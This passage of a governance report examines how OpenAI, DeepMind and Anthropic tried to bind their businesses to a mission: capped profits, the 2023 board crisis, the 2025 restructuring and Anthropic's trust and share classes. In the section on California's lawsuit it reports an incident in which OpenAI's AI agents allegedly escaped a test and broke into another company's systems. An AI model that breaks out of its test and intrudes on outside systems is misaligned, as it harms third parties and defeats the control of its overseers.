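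24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan's $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) reports that these early investors would be paid before Microsoft. According to the technology writer Siegler, Microsoft would receive 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49 percent after that. The nonprofit would receive the excess only after everyone else had reached their caps, so a dollar above one investor's cap would go first to anyone still below theirs.

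The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) reports that OpenAI also reserved the right to delay all payouts by reinvesting every dollar of profit until it had built AGI. The article also describes a rule change that would raise the 100-times cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. After four increases, the limit in the example would rise from $1 billion to about $2.07 billion.

Altman nevertheless cited the design as a safeguard in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. According to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, he told senators that the nonprofit controlled the company, that independent directors held no equity, and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI.

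### Microsoft's money and rights

Microsoft started as a supplier. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million and a role in publicizing its cloud service. After OpenAI created the partnership, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

In the 2019 deal, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would not do so if that conflicted with its mission.

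Microsoft's rights grew with its investments. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company obtained an exclusive license to build commercial products from OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected its use of the technology. Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's cloud bills as well as from its share of the profits.

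Under the original agreements, Microsoft had no right to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The nonprofit's directors could therefore, in principle, end Microsoft's access to new technology. This was a strong formal protection, but it also meant that Microsoft could lose a great deal if the board acted independently.

Microsoft's planning papers from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That was about seven times its $13 billion investment. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 deal without properly assessing what it received. He assumed the facts were as Musk's side presented them.

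### The retreat from openness

OpenAI planned from the start to become less open. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that "it's totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, but that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, replying "Yup." But in its public tax filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI described itself as part of a larger community with which it wanted to share openly (Fortune, 2026).

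The first major test was GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version but held back the full model, fearing people would use it to produce spam, impersonate others and write fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI did not release its 2020 model, GPT-3, at all. Customers sent text to its servers through a programming interface, or API, and paid for the replies. OpenAI explained that sales would fund its research, that few others could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. That September, Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to the model itself.

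When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. The GPT-4 technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

OpenAI's safety argument is reasonable, because nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights, whereas the owner of an API can block a user or fix a fault. The staged release of GPT-2 fits this argument well, since OpenAI had no product to protect and published the full model within nine months.

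The safety argument explains less about OpenAI's later decisions. An API makes misuse easier to stop, but it also lets OpenAI charge for every request. Safety might justify keeping GPT-3 from the public, but it does not explain why only one company should have a license to the model. Withholding GPT-4's size keeps little from criminals that they could use, though the information could help a competitor.

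This conduct had drifted from the 2015 announcement. The Charter had forecast that OpenAI would publish less, but that excuses only part of the drift, because the Charter did not mention protecting OpenAI from competitors. As a result of the change, users who left could no longer take the product with them.

### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The three directors from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority could add or remove directors and dismiss the chief executive. No investor or member could vote the directors out.

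Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had gathered evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell different people opposite things. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because the board was used to being told little.

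On November 17 the four other directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chairman. In public, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned that day. The board appointed Murati as interim chief executive and replaced her within three days.

Nadella had no warning of the dismissal. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city" and testified that directors would not clearly explain the dismissal, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had done the legal work to set up a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, The American Bazaar reports. It then offered jobs to all OpenAI employees.

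More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

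Sutskever signed too, and five days after the dismissal he and the other directors voted to reinstate Altman. He testified that he had wanted to save OpenAI from destruction and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

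The trial showed how much influence Altman and Microsoft had over the choice of replacement directors. Jurors saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed possible candidates. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial*, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval. Altman said he came back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people.

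### Why formal control failed

The directors reversed the decision by their own vote; no court or shareholder overruled them. They still had their legal power, but Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and held a license to its technology, and the employees could take their knowledge with them. Together, Microsoft and the employees could have rebuilt much of OpenAI elsewhere.

The staff and Microsoft thus had something close to a right to fork OpenAI, while the public had none. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position would not have disappeared if OpenAI had collapsed, saying, "We have agency." In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had dismissed Musk's view that the ability to leave was their greatest power. They were right that the company could survive one person leaving, but it could not survive losing nearly all its staff.

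The 2019 safeguards did not address this threat. Employees had agreed that the Charter came before their financial stakes, but nobody could require them to keep working. The rule barring directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicts worked as written, but the outside directors still had to consider hundreds of employees who had stakes. Sutskever's testimony now supports part of the account in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

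The board also weakened its own position. It depended on Altman for information, and McCauley testified that directors doubted they could trust what he told them. When they fired him, they had no permanent successor ready and gave the staff little reason to support them. A fuller explanation might have persuaded more employees to stay, but it would not have removed Microsoft's job offer or their interest in the share sale.

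ICANN risked little by refusing the sale of .org because the registry kept running under its old owner, whereas OpenAI's directors could enforce their decision only by risking the organization they were supposed to protect. They had complained about honesty and oversight rather than concentrated power, so the reversal of their decision is stronger evidence that the board's control was weak than that OpenAI had drifted from its mission. Their successors inherited the same legal powers, but The Economist expected them to be more attuned to investors' interests.

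## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: the restructuring and its first year

In December 2024, about a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion that October could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

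*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the 2025 open letter, later compared this plan with what OpenAI finally did. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers. State attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their authority over OpenAI's business, because the charity would no longer have run anything important.

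Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated. Musk was already suing OpenAI, and former employees, law professors and nonprofits campaigned against the restructuring.

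On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed itself and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI still intended to remove the caps on investors' profits, so the campaign continued. On May 15, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta about a petition against the restructuring, saying that it complied with the law and that many of the petition's legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

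In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for 20 commitments. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28. The table summarizes the coalition's comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the for-profit | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
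| Directors' priority | The mission | At best, a balance with investors' interests | The mission on safety and security, a balance on other matters |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No provision | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a warrant for more shares |

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

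The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that let it alone appoint the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Both the foundation and the company's shareholders can remove directors, but the shareholders need a two-thirds vote and may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that investors could use this power against directors who put the mission first.

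For now, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would be difficult. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, the other shareholders would need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach the required two-thirds of the total. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 10 percent, they would need about 74 percent. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

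The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells its main assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, creates new shares that can vote for directors.

The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. If a new model would earn $1 billion next quarter, but nobody has finished testing whether it helps people make weapons, the directors cannot count the money as a reason to release it. But they may weigh investors' interests against the mission when they set prices, choose partners or lobby a legislature.

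OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety or security issue, so its directors might classify selling one government or company exclusive use of its best model as ordinary business, even though the sale would concentrate power. Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's summary of its conditions mentions concentrated power. Both rely on the Charter, which the company must publish and follow as a set of principles. The coalition notes that OpenAI did not write the Charter's promise to stop competing into the company's certificate of incorporation, so the promise does not legally bind the company. The Charter's promise about concentrated power is also missing from the certificate and is not legally binding either.

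The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights or a move out of the state. The attorney general cannot veto these changes under the agreement, but the notice would give him time to go to court. The Foundation must pay for any experts he hires to review a change. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

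The Foundation lost one important protection, because Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. The coalition called the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss" but conceded that such governance would have been hard to combine with a public share offering.

### What happened to the nonprofit's share

Under the capped-profit design, the nonprofit was entitled to all the value OpenAI would ever distribute above the total of all the caps, or to nothing if the value distributed never exceeded that total. The nonprofit now owns about 26 percent of the company, which entitles it to about 26 percent of all the value distributed.

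The nonprofit's old claim, V − C, and its new claim, 0.26V, are worth the same when V = C/0.74. The nonprofit does better under the new terms only if V is below that value.

OpenAI has never disclosed C. If it were, for example, $370 billion, the break-even value would be $500 billion, which is also the value of the whole company implied by OpenAI's $130 billion figure for the Foundation's stake.

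| Value distributed (V) | Old claim (V − C) | New claim (0.26V) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $630 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.63 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are safer for the nonprofit if OpenAI disappoints and much worse if it becomes enormously profitable. The caps were meant for the second case, because a company that captured a large part of the world's income would concentrate wealth more than any company before it. Even a modest chance of such profits has a large effect on the expected value of the nonprofit's claim. If V were equally likely to be $200 billion or $2 trillion, the old claim would be worth $815 billion on average and the new one $286 billion.

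The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer, most importantly the growth of the caps. If every cap rose by 20 percent a year, the rate The Economist reported for the 100-times cap, and OpenAI paid out nothing for 15 years, C would grow from $370 billion to about $5.7 trillion. The old claim would then be worth nothing even if OpenAI distributed $5 trillion.

The warrant improves the new terms for the Foundation by giving it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. If the caps had stayed fixed at $370 billion and OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to about 93 percent to match its old claim. The coalition also fears that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor fast growth over caution.

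The formula also leaves out the nonprofit's old stake of about 2 percent, the later sale of new shares that reduce everyone's percentage, and the timing of the nonprofit's returns. The Foundation can expect to sell shares within a few years, whereas under the old design it might have waited decades while OpenAI reinvested its profits. The formula assigns no value to the control that the nonprofit gave up.

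Public pressure probably improved the terms for the nonprofit. In January 2025 the press reported that it might receive about $30 billion. The next month a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for its assets. OpenAI's board refused, but the offer made $30 billion hard to defend. California made its agreement conditional on terms that were fair to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". Outsiders cannot check whether the terms met that condition without knowing the size of the caps and the warrant.

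### Musk v. Altman

Musk had sued in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by using his donations to build a business for private profit, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI answered that it had never promised Musk it would remain only a nonprofit and that he had waited too long to sue.

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind her. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and ruled for OpenAI.

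Musk lost because he sued after the legal deadline, which exists so that people need not defend old decisions forever. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to him or to the public. OpenAI can fairly say that it won, but the verdict does not prove that it kept its mission or that it broke it. Only an appeals court could now revive Musk's claims.

Musk was unusually well placed to bring the case: he was a founder, had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, and could afford years of litigation. If even he sued too late, enforcement of OpenAI's mission depends mostly on the two attorneys general. The trial still helped them and the public by making OpenAI's directors describe under oath how the new structure works.

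### The safety committee at work

When the attorneys general announced the agreements, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying it had never imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported unanswered questions about what would keep the Foundation independent.

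Weissman overlooked November 2023, when the board did try to overrule the company's leadership and failed. Kolter's trial testimony has since provided better evidence against his view. Kolter said that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody at the company had resisted. A September progress report, Not For Private Gain (2026), quotes his testimony.

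These delays are the first known cases in which the nonprofit used its power over OpenAI and was not reversed. They were much easier to accept than the dismissal of a chief executive, since a delayed model still reaches the market. Neither Kolter nor OpenAI has said which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long, so outsiders cannot tell whether it refused anything the company badly wanted.

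The September report found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors overseeing a company that may be testing several models at once. However, the Foundation already has the power to get the committee help. Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs without charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree.

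At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation "a grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean little, but it still fits poorly with an agreement that makes a Foundation committee responsible for overseeing safety.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them for neglecting the mission. Most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board, so using this power could mean dismissing themselves. The arrangement relies on these directors keeping their two sets of duties separate, and they must take annual training on how to do so.

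Both agreements gave OpenAI a year to have two Foundation directors, Kolter and one other, who do not sit on the company's board. In its September report, the coalition marked this commitment as still to be determined. OpenAI met it on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research group and later worked on AI safety in the US government. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight and the safety committee's work.

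Critics at the website *OpenAI Report Card* accept that the appointment met the requirement but suspect it was a public relations move after a summer of bad news. Whatever the motive, Christiano knows the company's technical work and can judge for himself what its managers tell the committee, which the directors of 2023 found hard to do. But only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board, so the other nine can outvote them on everything.

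The directors' independence from the company's business is another problem. The company's board decides which of its own directors are independent. Altman is the only one who works there, but the two bankers who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also lists deals with firms in which OpenAI's leaders own stakes. The largest, signed about two months after the agreements, is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shareholders include Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo. Such ties do not prove that a contract was bad for OpenAI, but they give the Foundation a reason to want more directors without them.

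Of the 20 commitments, the coalition rated five as met and eight as presumably met, in most cases because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially unmet: the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions, the support owed to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's board. The coalition's members have opposed the restructuring from the start, but their ratings are careful and give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt where they lacked information.

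### California sues

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over a security incident that July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, putting growth ahead of safety, and answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

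OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that Bonta had singled OpenAI out. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

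Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, whether or not it has a nonprofit. The suit shows that he is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it does not test the agreement he signed a year earlier. The coalition's question about the incident also remains open. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the safety committee had heard about earlier failures in testing, although OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

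### The Foundation's grants

The Foundation had $167 billion in assets in 2025 and granted $41 million that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 in assets. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Foundation received most of that wealth at the end of October, in shares it could not easily sell.

The OpenAI Foundation's later promises are much larger. When the restructuring took place, it announced $25 billion for health and for AI resilience, meaning technical work to limit the harm AI can do, but set no dates. In March 2026 it pledged to grant at least $1 billion within a year, according to Associated Press (2026). It made its first full-time hires that month. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs its resilience program, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research, runs the one on life sciences. By September the foundation was describing projects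 on public health data and weather forecasts for small farmers, though it still had no chief executive.

If the Foundation were a private foundation under US tax law, it would have to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year. The coalition valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, which would make the payout about $10 billion, ten times the pledge. New foundations often start slowly, and hurried grants can waste money. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money for resilience is worth more now than it will be in ten years.

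The grants do little to increase or reduce concentrated power. A foundation can fund cures for diseases with money from a company that dominates its field, as foundations built on industrial fortunes have done. The OpenAI Foundation also depends on OpenAI for nearly all its wealth, so slowing the company down would reduce what the foundation can give.

### The missing word "safely"

In its earlier tax filings, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without being constrained by a need to make money. In its filing for 2024, it removed the references to safety and to making money, and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the change to the restructuring, and critics have cited it since.

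OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the mission in its tax filing is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The shorter wording is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI wrote before it had any investors. The tax filing only summarizes the mission, and the legal text is in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. The restructuring did not change that text, and Delaware's summary of it still refers to safe development. The restructuring agreements also gave safety a legal priority that the word "safely" in the tax filing never had.

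The lost phrase about financial return deserves more attention than it has had, because it described what made OpenAI different from other AI companies. Its removal matches what happened to the business. A promise to benefit humanity no longer sets OpenAI apart. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) opens with quotations in which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all make that promise.

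### The annual report and the public offering

OpenAI agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. It had not published one by early September 2026, and it appears not to have done so by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The agreement sets no exact date, so the report may just be late. But it is the only commitment written mainly for the public, and the coalition had asked OpenAI to use it to define safety and security decisions and explain what the committee does.

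In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The coalition's September report cited press accounts of an offering in 2027 or sooner.

A public offering would let the Foundation sell shares and give away the proceeds. It would also force the company to describe its share classes and risks in a prospectus, from which outsiders may learn more about the Foundation's powers than they know now. But new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage and make it easier for investors to remove directors. The special shares should survive an offering, because only the Foundation can give them up and California must have 21 days' notice. OpenAI has not confirmed that they will, or that the safety committee's contract will stay in force.

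### A promise to resist concentrated power

In its public policy agenda of June 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed "Democratization" first among five principles and promised to resist AI's potential to concentrate power. In another statement that year, it said it wanted to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

Some of OpenAI's conduct fits its founding purpose of preventing concentrated power. In August 2025 it released two models whose weights anyone can download, its first open language models since GPT-2. It also gave its format for instructing coding agents to the Linux Foundation's new body. In August 2026 it announced, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, that it would offer tools, training and expertise to public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. OpenAI also sells AI to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in what these overseers learn, but they may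 still benefit because few others could teach them.

OpenAI still controls its most capable models, and the restructuring made that control more valuable to investors by removing the caps on their returns. OpenAI has not explained how it would carry out its Charter's promise to stop competing with a trustworthy rival.

OpenAI defends the restructuring by arguing that its mission needs a successful company. *Our structure* says the new form ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together". This is often true of access to AI, because a company with more money can serve more people at lower prices. It is much less true of control, because a few directors can decide what a model will do, who may buy it and when to withdraw it, even if a billion people use it.

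Altman's June 2015 plan, which left control with five people, had the same gap. OpenAI has moved less from that plan than its critics say. It has moved further from its public announcement of December 2015, in which it promised to be free from financial obligations, and from its capped-profit design of 2019.

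## Other AI organizations: DeepMind, Anthropic and the open-model nonprofits

DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors, were never nonprofits. DeepMind started in London in 2010 as an ordinary company, and Google bought it in 2014. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, in 2021. The founders of both companies still tried to hold owners to a mission, at DeepMind through the terms of the sale and at Anthropic by dividing up the shareholders' votes. Elon Musk did less to bind xAI to a mission. He set it up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

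### DeepMind's terms of sale

Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also asked for safety conditions. Hassabis later said Google had agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also promised an ethics board, but the company never published the agreement or the names of the board's members. The board reportedly met once, in August 2015, at the offices of Musk's company SpaceX.

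DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal form. According to The Wall Street Journal, they suggested a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. In April 2021 they told their staff that the talks had ended without an agreement. Google would keep full ownership, and a council of mostly Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

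DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It lost £477 million in 2019, the year its parent company waived a debt of £1.1 billion, and nearly all its revenue came from other companies in the same group. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the computers, the code and the patents. They had much more bargaining power in 2014, when other companies also wanted to buy DeepMind, and they should have got a written agreement on its legal form then.

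Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In February 2025 it withdrew a public promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and that December the Defense Department put Google's Gemini models, which DeepMind develops, on a new AI service for its staff. Because the 2014 agreement is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Google renegotiated the military condition or stopped observing it. DeepMind's conditions were promises from an owner to its own subsidiary, and no outsider could enforce them in the way that ICANN could refuse the sale of .org.

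### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose does not include preventing concentrated power, so Anthropic could fulfill it completely and still become the most powerful company in its field.

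To protect this purpose, Anthropic created a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. Anthropic says it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The Trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic says they own none of the company's stock and do not share in its profits.

Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a summary of the final prospectus. They must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone, but in Zinner's account the committee cannot veto the choice. The committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but KSL's *Who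 controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of the board seats.

The Trust had four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed for its offering. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organization. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke formerly led the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and their backgrounds support that view. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

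Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval. It gained the right to a majority in February 2026 but has seldom had one. Its fourth director, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April, but another of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer. That left three directors on each side, and the certificate of incorporation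 then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

Trustees have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, they cannot stop the release of a model and can only choose directors who might stop it. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus is unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

### Five classes of stock

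The public offering added a second center of control. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares of Class A stock, one of five classes, at $83 each, and the sale closed on November 20.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes, divided among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
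| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | One share, held by the Trust | The election of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general votes elect the other three directors and decide ordinary shareholder matters. The founders had no extra voting power before this plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

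Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish all its government contracts, and every owner of Class A stock except the founders supports the idea. If at least four of the seven founders oppose it, they cast the Class F share against it, and the proposal fails with less than 49.9 percent of the vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a proposal that won 60 percent of the Class A votes would win 60 percent of the total and pass.

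The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80 percent of their stock, as they have pledged, they would own about 2 percent of the company but keep 50.1 percent of the general votes. New share issues cannot dilute the Class F share, which disappears only after their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

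Class T stock does not expire. Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups that serve overlapping three-year terms, so that nobody can replace all the directors at once.

### An attempt to remove the Trust

Abolishing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust takes more than a majority of the general votes. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that, under the original rule, a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees. The required share would rise over time as the technology grew more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune described a paper by the legal scholar Jesse Fried, who preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's, partly because investors could end the Trust if its trustees did their job badly.

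Before the offering, it was hard to check whether stockholders could override the Trust. The writer known as loops found no way for them to do so in the certificate of incorporation. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

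The October filing gave employees a part in such decisions. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees probably have this power through their Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that this stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says it carries a vote on specified protections.

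Suppose, for example, that the Trust's directors dismiss Dario Amodei, and that the other founders want to abolish the Trust in response. Suppose also, for illustration, that this takes 85 percent of the general votes. The founders hold 50.1 percent. The other 34.9 percent would have to come from Class A stock, so they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes. Amazon and Google could not help them, because their combined 28 percent of the company carries no general votes.

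Outside investors could not abolish the Trust against the founders' wishes if doing so required more than half of the general votes, since all the Class A stock together has only 49.9 percent. If Mowshowitz is right, however, the founders could abolish it without the investors. If the Trust dismissed their chief executive, they could vote their own shares to remove it and ask the employees to vote the same way.

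OpenAI's employees reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 by threatening to leave, although they had no legal right to decide the matter. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote in such a dispute. The founders would still have to persuade the employees, who might side with the trustees. But Anthropic's employees own valuable stock, as OpenAI's did, and they work for the founders.

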